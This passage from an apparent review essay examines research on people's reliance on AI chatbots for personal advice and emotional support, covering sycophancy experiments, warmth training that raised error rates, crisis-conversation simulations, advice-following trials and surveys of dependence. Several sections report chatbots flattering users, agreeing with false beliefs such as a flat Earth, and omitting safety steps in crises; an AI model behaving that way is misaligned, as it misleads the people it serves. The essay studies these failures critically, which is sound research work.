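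In the live chat, people who received sycophantic advice were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions (last row). Half of them apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with three-quarters of those who received non-sycophantic advice.

The row on trust matters most for acceptance surveys. Sycophancy raised ratings of both quality and competence, the part of trust closest to perceived reliability. Participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "honest". Someone who chose an adviser on perceived reliability alone would therefore have picked the sycophantic one. That is a problem for the worry about surveys, which assumes that people would be safer if they gave more weight to reliability.

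In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. Participants who were told that an AI wrote it trusted the writer's competence about half a point less, but the reply changed their judgment of the dispute just as much.

These findings call for caution for two reasons. First, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so part of the preference for sycophancy could be a dislike of criticism. Second, nobody had judged who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In those cases, the sycophantic chatbot gave sound advice, though for a poor reason. The imagined disputes avoid this problem only by treating the forum's verdict as correct.

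Ibrahim and colleagues included the neutral option that had been missing. They had 500 people chat briefly with an affirming, an impartial and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The affirming chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. So when people can compare chatbots, many seem to know that they are choosing one for how it makes them feel rather than for its advice. A person who meets only one chatbot, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, has nothing to compare it with and may assume that its advice is good because the conversation feels good.

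Users show a similar preference in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by calling someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for each type, though they were more common on subjects like relationships. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who rate conversations are not a random sample, but companies use such ratings to train later models.

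### Warmth and error

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects its accuracy. If it does, comfort and facts are harder to keep apart. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and one model each from Qwen and Mistral.

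Before and after training each model for warmth, the researchers tested it on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions, all of which have clear answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After the training, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions.

The gap between the warm and original models depended heavily on what the user said alongside the question. It grew to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a person who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with him. The woman with the sleeping pill is in a similar position, since she is upset and would like to hear that two glasses of wine don't count.

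Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, they did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models were as good as the originals at refusing harmful requests, and all but the smallest Llama model did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

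These results concern factual questions, whose answers are the easiest to mark, and the models are from 2024. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training. Still, the experiment shows that the tasks can interfere with one another. A person who sensibly picks the chatbot that comforts her best may get a worse source of medical information.

### Crises and long conversations in 2026

Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which users asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued with Claude and 9% when they didn't. Pushing back may have made Claude's answers worse, though it would be a good way to test a human adviser.

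Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems modelled on these situations. It tested them by having each continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and a second new model, Mythos Preview, also improved. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was assessing its own products and used another Claude model as the grader. It also changed many other things between the two versions, so it could not attribute the improvement to the new training. The grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, so the test did not measure whether its advice turned out well.

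Besides being sycophantic, a chatbot can fail by leaving things out, and Min and colleagues studied such omissions over long-term use. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. A small language model, Qwen 3-8B, simulated the user. The assistant was Gemma 4-31B, an open-weight model, with a memory system that the researchers designed to resemble those of commercial chatbots. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user revealed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an anxiety crisis halfway through. In half of those, the user later brought the crisis up again.

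Harmful advice was rare. On average, 1.8% of the sessions the researchers scored contained something listed as unproductive in their clinicians' guide, and 69% contained at least one thing the guide recommended. Omissions were more common, mostly failures to follow up or plan next steps.

| Type of crisis | Sessions with expected support missing, user never returned to the crisis | Sessions with expected support missing, user returned to it |
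|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |

The assistant's timing was also worse in crisis conversations, where about 7% of its advice was premature, compared with 2% in calm stretches of the same simulations. With anxious users, it also tended to fall behind. In the simulations where the user never returned to the crisis, 42% of its advice to anxious users who were ready to move on still treated them as though they needed calming. This could be unhelpful for someone prone to seeking reassurance.

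These rates come from one model talking to simulated users, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail in the same way, or whether anyone would be harmed. The formula for overreliance misses omissions like these because it counts only the advice a chatbot gives. A person could follow all of Gemma's good advice, reject the little that was bad, and still never be told to make a safety plan. She probably wouldn't notice, because she would need to know what a good reply should include.

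### A therapist, a friend or nothing

The human-factors definition of misuse compares relying on a tool with the alternative. In a laboratory the alternative is fixed, because a participant who doesn't use the detector has to look for the soldier herself. A person who feels low at midnight might have a therapist, a friend, a crisis line, a notebook or nothing, so whether a conversation with an AI tool is overreliance can depend on what else that person has.

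Suppose an evening with a chatbot improves someone's week by 3 points on some scale, and an evening with a friend improves it by 5. A woman who talks to the chatbot when she could have called the friend loses 2 points, which is misuse. A man with nobody to call would gain 3 points from the chatbot, so refusing to use it is disuse. If he did use it, nothing in the two transcripts would distinguish his conversation from hers.

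Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, diaries and group discussions. Many described difficulty getting support elsewhere. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Another kept some troubles from friends because people get tired of someone who is always complaining. The researchers conclude that apparent overreliance may reflect other support that had failed or was never there. All 18 were using chatbots at least weekly when they joined, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried one and found something better.

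The example of the friend who might get tired shows that the definition is ambiguous, because the chatbot could be compared with what the woman would otherwise have done or with the best option open to her. If she would never have called, her alternative was nothing, and the chatbot helped. But if the friend would have been glad to listen, as she might well have been, calling her was the best option and the chatbot was second best. A researcher who wants to know what the chatbot changed should use what the woman would actually have done, while a therapist advising her would care about what she could have done. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same evening, so a claim that people over-rely on chatbots means little without a specified comparison.

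Transcripts often don't show where users would have turned for support without the chatbot. In 22% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, users mentioned having turned to other sources of support, and some said they were asking Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. The company acknowledges that it cannot tell whom the other users would have asked. In experiments, researchers choose the baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, and the drop in social satisfaction over three weeks was relative to an impartial one. Those comparisons are the right ones for a company deciding how its chatbot should behave, but they don't show whether a lonely person would be better off with the sycophantic version than with no chatbot at all.

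The likely alternative to a chatbot also differs between tasks. Someone with the question about the sleeping pill can almost always consult another source, since the packet contains a leaflet and many places have a telephone line for such questions. Relying on a chatbot that might be wrong is hard to justify when a better source is available. Someone who wants company at midnight often has no alternative. Overreliance is therefore easier to prove when people use chatbots for facts than when they use them for comfort, which is what many users want.

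## Do users follow chatbot advice when it is poor?

In a large randomised trial in the UK, most people who got personal advice from a chatbot later said they had acted on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 adults in July 2025. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants chose a health, career or relationship problem and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned and reported whether they had followed its advice.

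The researchers randomly assigned people to nine versions of the conversation. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem, with instructions that varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific steps, and included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, used as a comparison, people discussed a hobby or interest. All participants knew that the advice came from a language model, and the researchers told them to treat it with caution.

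| Conversation | Participants who reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal problem, all eight versions | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot had personal information | 77.7% |
| Personal problem, chatbot had no personal information | 73.6% |
| Hobby or interest | 59.5% |

Of the three variations, only personal information made a detectable difference. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite the trial as showing that up to 79% of people followed the advice, "even for high-stakes, hard-to-reverse decisions". But Luettgau and colleagues describe the issues people raised as mostly low-stakes, so this wording makes most of the decisions sound more serious than they were.

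Still, some of the advice in the trial was high-stakes. A language model graded the main suggestion in each conversation for how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice. The rate varied more with the severity of the problem. It was highest for problems of intermediate severity and lowest (62%) for problems people considered very severe.

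Participants followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, which Luettgau and colleagues take as a possible sign that people misjudge the limits of AI. But their software flagged potentially harmful replies no more often in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones. Someone who gets equally good advice about a job offer and a gym routine makes no mistake by following both, because higher stakes increase the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

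Following the advice did not measurably improve well-being more than talking about a hobby. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who had followed advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than those who hadn't, but the gap was the same in the hobby group. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either conversation compares with none.

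### What predicted following

After the conversation, participants rated the advice for concreteness, safety, surprise and value, and rated their intention to follow it. Each extra point of intention was associated with almost double the odds of following the advice (β = 0.66, odds ratio about 1.9). Participants also had slightly higher odds of following advice they found more surprising. Ratings of value and safety had no detectable additional association with following the advice.

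This supports a narrow version of the argument's second step, that intention leads to reliance. People who have heard a particular piece of advice and intend to follow it often report doing so. In an acceptance survey, people answer a vaguer question before they have received any advice. The results for value and safety do not rule out a role for these beliefs, which may have affected intention first.

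In the trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, and education made no detectable difference. In the seven-country survey, chatbot use seemed to depend least on trust among older users and those without degrees. The trial showed no sign that either group followed more advice, as one might expect if this made them over-rely on chatbots.

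### Why a high follow rate is not yet overreliance

The trial could not measure how people respond to harmful advice, because the researchers designed it to filter such advice out. A second language model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw it, and the system replaced any that were flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. If the remaining advice was sound, the error was disuse by the 24% who didn't follow it.

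The filter probably let some harmless but poor advice through, though it is hard to say how much. To train it, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade thousands of example replies for harm. Agreement between graders ranged from .11 to .35 depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples. If professionals disagree this much about whether advice is harmful, it is hard to say that a user who follows a mediocre suggestion about her marriage is over-relying on it.

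Even without a filter, the overall follow rate would be a poor measure of overreliance because it does not separate good advice from bad. It also includes things people would have done anyway, such as going to bed earlier. Participants answered yes or no from memory, so someone who tried one of six suggestions could have answered yes. Some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

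### Messages that raised intention and lowered overreliance risk

In a randomised experiment, changes that made students keener to use a chatbot also reduced how far they said they would over-rely on it. If intention to use a chatbot predicts overreliance, such changes should tend to increase it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure.

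Each student read one of four descriptions of the chatbot. One included a privacy assurance, one included a professional-boundary warning, one included both and one included neither. The privacy assurance was a promise to collect little personal information, protect it and explain its use. The warning was that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that people in severe or urgent distress should contact a professional. The students then rated their agreement with statements on five-point scales, and the table gives the average scores for the 192 students in each group.

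| | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Safe-use intention | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Overreliance risk | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

Averaged over the groups with and without the privacy assurance, the warning raised safe-use intention by 0.27 points, lowered overreliance risk by 0.53 and raised the intention to seek professional help by 0.50. The privacy assurance, averaged the same way, raised safe-use intention more (by 0.45) but lowered overreliance risk much less (by 0.16). Students whose chatbot had both messages reported the strongest safe-use intention and the lowest overreliance risk, so treating strong intention as a sign of overreliance would have been misleading here.

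The wording of the scales explains part of this. "Safe-use intention" meant willingness to use the chatbot as a supplementary source of general support in appropriate situations. A student who planned to use it instead of a therapist might have scored low. Ordinary acceptance surveys don't include these limits in their questions, so their intention scores could relate to overreliance differently.

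The overreliance scale covered following advice without checking it with a professional, delaying care because the chatbot seemed helpful, and treating its replies as professional advice. Students who had just read the warning knew what a responsible answer would be, and may have given it whether or not they would act that way.

All the outcomes were stated responses to a scenario. No student talked to the chatbot or could follow bad advice from it. "Calibrated trust" was also a questionnaire score, combining confidence with awareness of limits, and it could not be compared with the chatbot's reliability because the chatbot was imaginary. The experiment shows that a message can make people more willing to use a chatbot without making them say they would depend on it too much, but it does not show whether they would behave that way.

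### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

Researchers have measured overreliance directly by giving people answers that the researchers knew were wrong. Glasswings' *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* (2026), a blog post quoting a press report, describes one such experiment with reasoning and knowledge questions. The 359 participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

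Their discrimination was therefore only .13, compared with .60 in the camouflage experiment. One likely reason is that participants in that experiment had seen the photographs themselves, while someone who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question has little basis for doubting a confident chatbot.

An experiment on financial advice shows that misleading AI recommendations can also turn people away from good judgments of their own. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that more than 87% of one financially capable group chose correctly without advice, but fewer than 50% did so after a misleading AI recommendation. The difference suggests that the recommendation led at least 37 in every 100 people to give up a correct choice. This is stronger evidence of overreliance than the quiz, because the comparison shows what people would have done unaided.

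#### Explanations and sources

The form of an answer can change how often people follow it when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without a supporting explanation, and with and without links to sources.

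| Added to the answer | Rated quality of justification | Following of correct answers | Following of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher | Higher, by less | Lower |

Explanations and sources both made people rate the answers as better justified and more useful for deciding what to do. Both also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. But explanations increased overreliance, while sources reduced it. Since favourable ratings could accompany either more or less overreliance, it is hard to infer overreliance from how highly people rate a tool.

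Kim and colleagues also found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these arose naturally rather than by design, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

Sources help only if people open them and find something that casts doubt on the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked the links. They also summarise research on uncertainty signals, which highlight the doubtful parts of an answer or warn that it may be wrong. Only some of these signals helped people rely on answers more appropriately.

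### What carries over to emotional support

The results apply most directly to factual questions that come up in a supportive conversation, such as whether a sleeping pill is safe with wine. As in the quiz, the user often cannot check the answer from her own knowledge, but a link to the packet leaflet could help her catch a mistake. The mistakes are also realistic. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial of nearly 1,300 people whose lead medical practitioner, Rebecca Payne, warned that language models can give wrong diagnoses and miss signs that someone needs urgent help.

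People could be either better or worse at rejecting poor advice when it is personal. A woman asking about her sister has far more information about her sister than the chatbot has, so she may notice a suggestion that could never work. That makes her more like the participants who could see the photograph. But she may be upset, and she may already want to do what the chatbot recommends. The experiments on sycophantic replies suggest that she would then have trouble recognising bad advice. Links are also less useful for personal advice, because she can't look up whether she should apologise.

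Chatbot advice can change people's judgments on questions with no agreed answer. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people on a track. When ChatGPT argued in favour, 70% thought it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. The results were almost the same when ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument. Researchers can't call this influence overreliance without first deciding which answer is right.

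In a newer experiment, Landes and co-workers varied the quality of an AI's reasons for its moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Although this seems to conflict with the earlier result, the two are compatible if people don't require a reason but do notice a bad one. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' participants rejected answers with self-contradictory explanations more often than answers with no explanation.

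Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to everyday use by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no personal information. In all three groups, participants rated the chatbot as more useful and competent as the days passed, and said they were increasingly willing to take its advice.

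However, willingness to take advice did not always match ratings of competence. After the first conversation, the groups with personalised chatbots rated their chatbots' competence as highly as the control group did, but were clearly less willing to take the chatbots' advice (by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. If so, people held back for a reason unrelated to the quality of the advice, as some students in the camouflage experiments did.

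On the last day, participants also did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions they accepted. They did the task only once, so it can't show whether overreliance grew along with the usefulness ratings over the five days. Accepting an impossible use for a household object is also very different from acting on bad advice about a divorce.

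### An experiment that could settle the question

The UK trial tracked real decisions but removed harmful advice. Kim and colleagues varied whether answers were correct, but used factual questions with nothing personal at stake. A decisive experiment would give people an acceptance questionnaire, then both sound and poor advice about their own lives.

Sleep would be a good subject because many people with low mood sleep badly, and clinicians could agree beforehand on suggestions that are sound (getting up at the same time every day) or poor but fairly harmless (napping for two hours every afternoon). The researchers would exclude any suggestion the clinicians disagreed on. Participants would try the chatbot briefly and then rate its usefulness and reliability on separate scales. They would also rate their own judgment about sleep and say where else they could get advice.

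Over the following weeks, the chatbot would give each participant four sound and four poor suggestions in random order. Before each suggestion, participants would record what they already planned to do and how sure they were. A sleep diary and a wrist sensor would show whether they had changed their habits, which would be better than relying on what they remembered three weeks later.

Let U be a person's rating of usefulness and R their rating of reliability, both in standard deviations from the average. G is 1 for a sound suggestion and 0 for a poor one. The chance that the person follows a suggestion is then approximately

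P(follow) = a + cU + dR + (b + eU + fR)G

G is 0 for poor advice, so the person's rate of overreliance is a + cU + dR. The part in brackets is their discrimination. For someone with average ratings, overreliance is a and discrimination is b.

The crucial number is e. It will be negative if the worry about surveys is right, because people who find the chatbot more useful will then be worse at telling sound advice from poor advice. People who think it more reliable should not show the same weakness. A positive c would not be enough, as the invented results below show.

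| | Sound advice followed | Poor advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 75% | 60% | .15 |
| User with high usefulness rating, if c = .10 and e = 0 | 85% | 70% | .15 |
| User with high usefulness rating, if c = .10 and e = −.10 | 75% | 70% | .05 |

In the second row, the enthusiast follows more advice of both kinds. If 90 of a chatbot's 100 suggestions are sound, her enthusiasm leads her to follow nine more good suggestions and one more bad one, which leaves her better off unless the bad one does a lot of harm. The enthusiast in the third row follows the extra bad suggestion but no extra good ones. A study that recorded only how often people follow poor advice would show the same result for both.

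About 1,000 participants would probably be enough. With only eight suggestions each, individual discrimination scores would be very noisy. But comparing the half of the sample who rated the chatbot most useful with the other half should reveal a difference of around six percentage points. The researchers could also give some people a chatbot with six poor suggestions out of eight and ask for the ratings again at the end, to see whether users notice how reliable it is.

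Consent would be the hardest part. People who know that some suggestions are deliberately poor will be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the researchers would have to describe the study in general terms and explain the details afterwards. An ethics committee might accept this for advice about afternoon naps, but probably not for advice about medication or suicidal thoughts, where failing to reject a bad answer matters most.

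## Repeated use, emotional dependence and delayed care

Overreliance on a chatbot can also build up over months, without any single piece of bad advice. People use the word for talking to a chatbot every night, being unable to calm down without it, and telling it about depression but not telling a doctor. Experiments that count how often people follow wrong answers don't measure any of these. A high usefulness rating might still predict them, but frequent use, emotional dependence and substitution for human help are different, so evidence about one is of little use for understanding the others.

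### How use, dependence and substitution come apart

A log of sessions records how often people use a chatbot, but not whether they depend on it emotionally or use it in place of professional care. Of the following three people, only the first would look like a heavy user. A student plans her day with ChatGPT every morning, but would go back to a notebook if it went down for a week. A widower writes to a chatbot only on Sunday evenings, but may dread the Sunday when it fails to load. A man asks a chatbot once about his panic attacks, feels reassured and cancels his doctor's appointment, so he has replaced a professional with a chatbot after a single conversation.

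The widower is emotionally dependent because he needs the chatbot to manage his feelings and suffers when he can't reach it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also makes the point that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing emotions.

Feeling close to a chatbot also differs from using it in place of people. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes an AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale measures emotional closeness and social substitution separately, so a person can score high on closeness without seeing friends less often.

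Many other questionnaires blur these differences. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the questions in 37 studies of problematic AI use matched what the studies were meant to measure. Only three studies measured dependence as an emotional bond. Others borrowed scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and some counted mere preference as a symptom. In one study, agreeing with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" raised a person's dependence score. Anyone who finds ChatGPT useful might agree, so a scale with such items will correlate with perceived usefulness partly because the items measure it.

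The seven-country survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues has a related problem, because its usage score combined how often people used the chatbot, how routine that use was, and whether they turned to it first. A high score could come from the student with her morning plan or from someone who no longer talks to his wife about important things.

### Usefulness and dependence in a Chinese survey

*An Empirical Study on Emotional Dependence and the Substitution Effect* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that perceived usefulness predicts emotional dependence. Liu surveyed professionals in large Chinese cities, including Shanghai and Beijing, about how useful, easy to use and trustworthy they found AI chatbots for mental support. Liu adapted the dependence scale from one for social media addiction. Its items covered, among other things, whether people had trouble putting the chatbot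 away when they felt low. Participants also rated whether they would consult a psychologist if they had serious emotional difficulties.

Liu's model assumes that each belief increases dependence, and that dependence lowers willingness to seek professional help. The indirect effect is the product of the coefficients for these two steps. Liu gives only a range for the second coefficient, but dividing the indirect effect by the first coefficient recovers each value.

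| Belief about chatbots | Belief to dependence | Dependence to help-seeking | Indirect effect on help-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | .778 | −.45 | −.350 |
| Ease of use | .546 | −.42 | −.232 |
| Trust | .578 | −.24 | −.137 (not significant) |

At face value, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on perceived usefulness scores more than three-quarters of a standard deviation above average on dependence. Through this dependence, the person is also about a third of a standard deviation less willing to see a psychologist. This survey comes closer than any other discussed here to confirming the worry about usefulness.

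But a link of .778 is suspiciously strong. Liu ran a separate model for each belief, and a standardised coefficient with a single predictor is a correlation. Random measurement error normally weakens correlations between questionnaires. If both scales had an internal consistency of .80, the correlation without that error would be about .97, which would make usefulness and dependence almost the same thing. That may well have been true in this questionnaire, because someone who keeps turning to a chatbot when she feels down will probably agree that it gives useful mental support.

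The questionnaire may also explain the gap between usefulness and trust. The trust scale had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was .538, where .70 is a common minimum), and Liu advises caution about the trust results. Correcting for measurement error in the trust scale alone would raise its link with dependence from .578 to about .79. The same correction would also raise the link for usefulness, but by less unless the usefulness scale was just as noisy. No model included both beliefs, so the survey can't show whether usefulness predicts dependence among people who trust chatbots equally.

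Liu also does not report the overall association between usefulness and willingness to see a psychologist. An indirect effect describes only one route between two variables, so people who find chatbots useful might be just as willing to see a psychologist as people who find them useless. This could happen if people who find chatbots useful are also more open to help of any kind, producing a direct effect of +.35 that cancels the indirect effect of −.35.

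The sample is another reason for doubt. Liu recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know, and kept 84 of the 138 participants after excluding those who gave incomplete or careless answers or had no chatbot experience. Liu also expected the link between dependence and help-seeking to be stronger among people who felt ashamed of seeking help and had never had therapy. Liu found no such pattern, but a sample of 84 is too small to rule one out.

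A larger survey, about design work rather than mental health, measured usefulness and reliability separately and found a weaker result, with the two in a different order. *Psychological mechanisms of perceived technological dependence on generative artificial intelligence tools* (Wei, Zhang and Heo, 2026) surveyed 526 design students. Dependence correlated .31 with usefulness, .36 with perceived reliability and .42 with trust. Those correlations imply regression weights of about .17 for usefulness and .27 for reliability when these are the only two predictors. The difference could easily be sampling error, but it does not support the idea that usefulness is what makes people dependent.

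Wei and colleagues define dependence as relying on AI tools in current work and expecting to be less efficient without them. An illustrator can depend on image software in this sense without distress. The students' intention to use AI tools correlated with their dependence at .64, but the dependence scale included habit and preference, which are close to intention.

### Frequent use among patients at a German clinic

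For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), Diel, Weber and colleagues questioned adults with at least one diagnosed mental disorder on their first visit to a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at a university hospital in Essen. The study ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Of the 812 people who answered the main question, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, mostly ChatGPT. Among the 217 users who reported how often they had done so in the previous three months, 32% said once, 54% weekly and 14% daily.

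Patients rated the chatbots from 0 to 100, giving them an average of 57 for usefulness and 50 for trustworthiness. Patients who gave higher ratings tended to use the chatbots more often, but the rank correlation was weak for both usefulness and trustworthiness (ρ = .21 for each). Each rating accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how patients ranked on frequency of use.

Even that weak link has several possible explanations. Patients might use a chatbot more because they like it, or come to like it through familiarity. Dissatisfied patients might also stop using it, so that the remaining frequent users are mostly satisfied. Ratings of usefulness and trustworthiness were also correlated, and Diel and colleagues suggest this may be because a general impression of the chatbot influenced every rating.

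#### Unhelpful in a crisis, but still in use

Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those (67.7%) had found it unhelpful. Diel and colleagues cross-tabulated these answers with recent use, so their data show how often the patients who found it unhelpful were still using a chatbot.

| Experience in a crisis | Used once in past three months | Used weekly | Used daily | Share using at least weekly |
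|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (39 patients) | 7 | 23 | 9 | 82% |
| Unhelpful (82 patients) | 17 | 52 | 13 | 79% |
| No use in a crisis (76 patients) | 40 | 32 | 4 | 47% |

Patients a chatbot had failed in a crisis were using one almost as often as patients it had helped. This looks like people continuing to use a tool despite poor results, as we would expect with misuse.

The timing makes that hard to establish. The crisis question covered a patient's whole life, while the frequency question covered the past three months, so some patients may have had the bad experience only a week before their clinic visit. The frequency question also had no option for "never", so a patient who had stopped using chatbots more than three months earlier would have had to skip it or choose an answer that didn't fit. Frequent users are also more likely to be using a chatbot when a crisis comes, which could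 explain why people with any crisis experience, good or bad, used chatbots more than the rest.

Continuing to use a chatbot could still be sensible. Patients described using chatbots to translate medical terms, understand laboratory results and structure their days. A man who found ChatGPT no help during a panic attack may still find it good at explaining a blood test. He would be over-relying on it if he kept using it during later attacks when something better was available. Nobody asked patients how many crises they had taken to a chatbot, what it had told them, or whom else they could have called.

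The clinic setting probably affects the 67.7% as well, because people who felt better after a chatbot conversation would have had less reason to come to Essen. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who use a chatbot in a crisis, suppose it helps 50. If 80% of those it fails later go to a clinic, but only 40% of those it helps do, the clinic will see 40 people the chatbot failed and 20 it helped. Two-thirds of these patients will call the chatbot unhelpful, although it helped half of those who tried it.

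A patient can find a chatbot helpful without getting better. A few patients with eating disorders, including one who mentioned having bulimia, used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss. An eating disorder can determine what a person wants from a chatbot, so she could be satisfied with correct calorie counts while her illness gets worse.

The study gives little evidence about emotional dependence because Diel and colleagues did not include a questionnaire for it. Of the 100 patients who wrote about their experiences, seven used a chatbot to make up for a lack of company. One described using it far too much, increasingly giving in and not stopping. Others may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

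### Do chatbots replace professional help?

In Essen, 27% of patients who had never had psychotherapy had used a chatbot for their mental health, compared with 30% of those who had been in psychotherapy before and 32% of those currently in treatment. These differences could easily be due to chance. Chatbot use and therapy evidently coexist, but this sample couldn't reveal much substitution because it included only people who had come to a clinic and missed those who had settled for ChatGPT instead.

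*AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* (Alissa, 2026) surveyed 134 women in Saudi Arabia, recruited through social media rather than a clinic, about how often they used AI for five purposes, such as understanding symptoms or finding reassurance. Women who used AI more often tended to report weaker intentions to see a mental health specialist or general practitioner about a serious emotional problem (correlation of −.45).

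In a regression, the standardised coefficient for frequency of use was −.38, while confidence in the AI's information made no detectable difference (β = .06). Confidence should have mattered if women were giving up on professionals because they believed the chatbot's answers. However, Alissa measured confidence with one item, and 58% of participants chose "somewhat confident", leaving little variation with which to detect an effect. The survey did not measure usefulness.

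Alissa warns that reluctance to see a professional may lead to AI use, rather than the reverse. This is plausible given that 65% of the women surveyed said a preference for dealing with problems alone made it hard to seek professional help. That preference could lead a woman both to ask a chatbot and to avoid a psychologist, even if the chatbot has no influence on her. The regression included the number of barriers each woman ticked, but it couldn't adjust for this preference properly, because a woman who ticked only self-reliance got the same score as one who ticked only cost.

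The negative correlation may be real, but its size is uncertain. Alissa planned for 385 participants and got about a third of that. The reported F statistic implies that the model explained 22% of the variance in help-seeking intentions, but the article gives 32%. Nobody can rerun the analysis because the individual data no longer exist.

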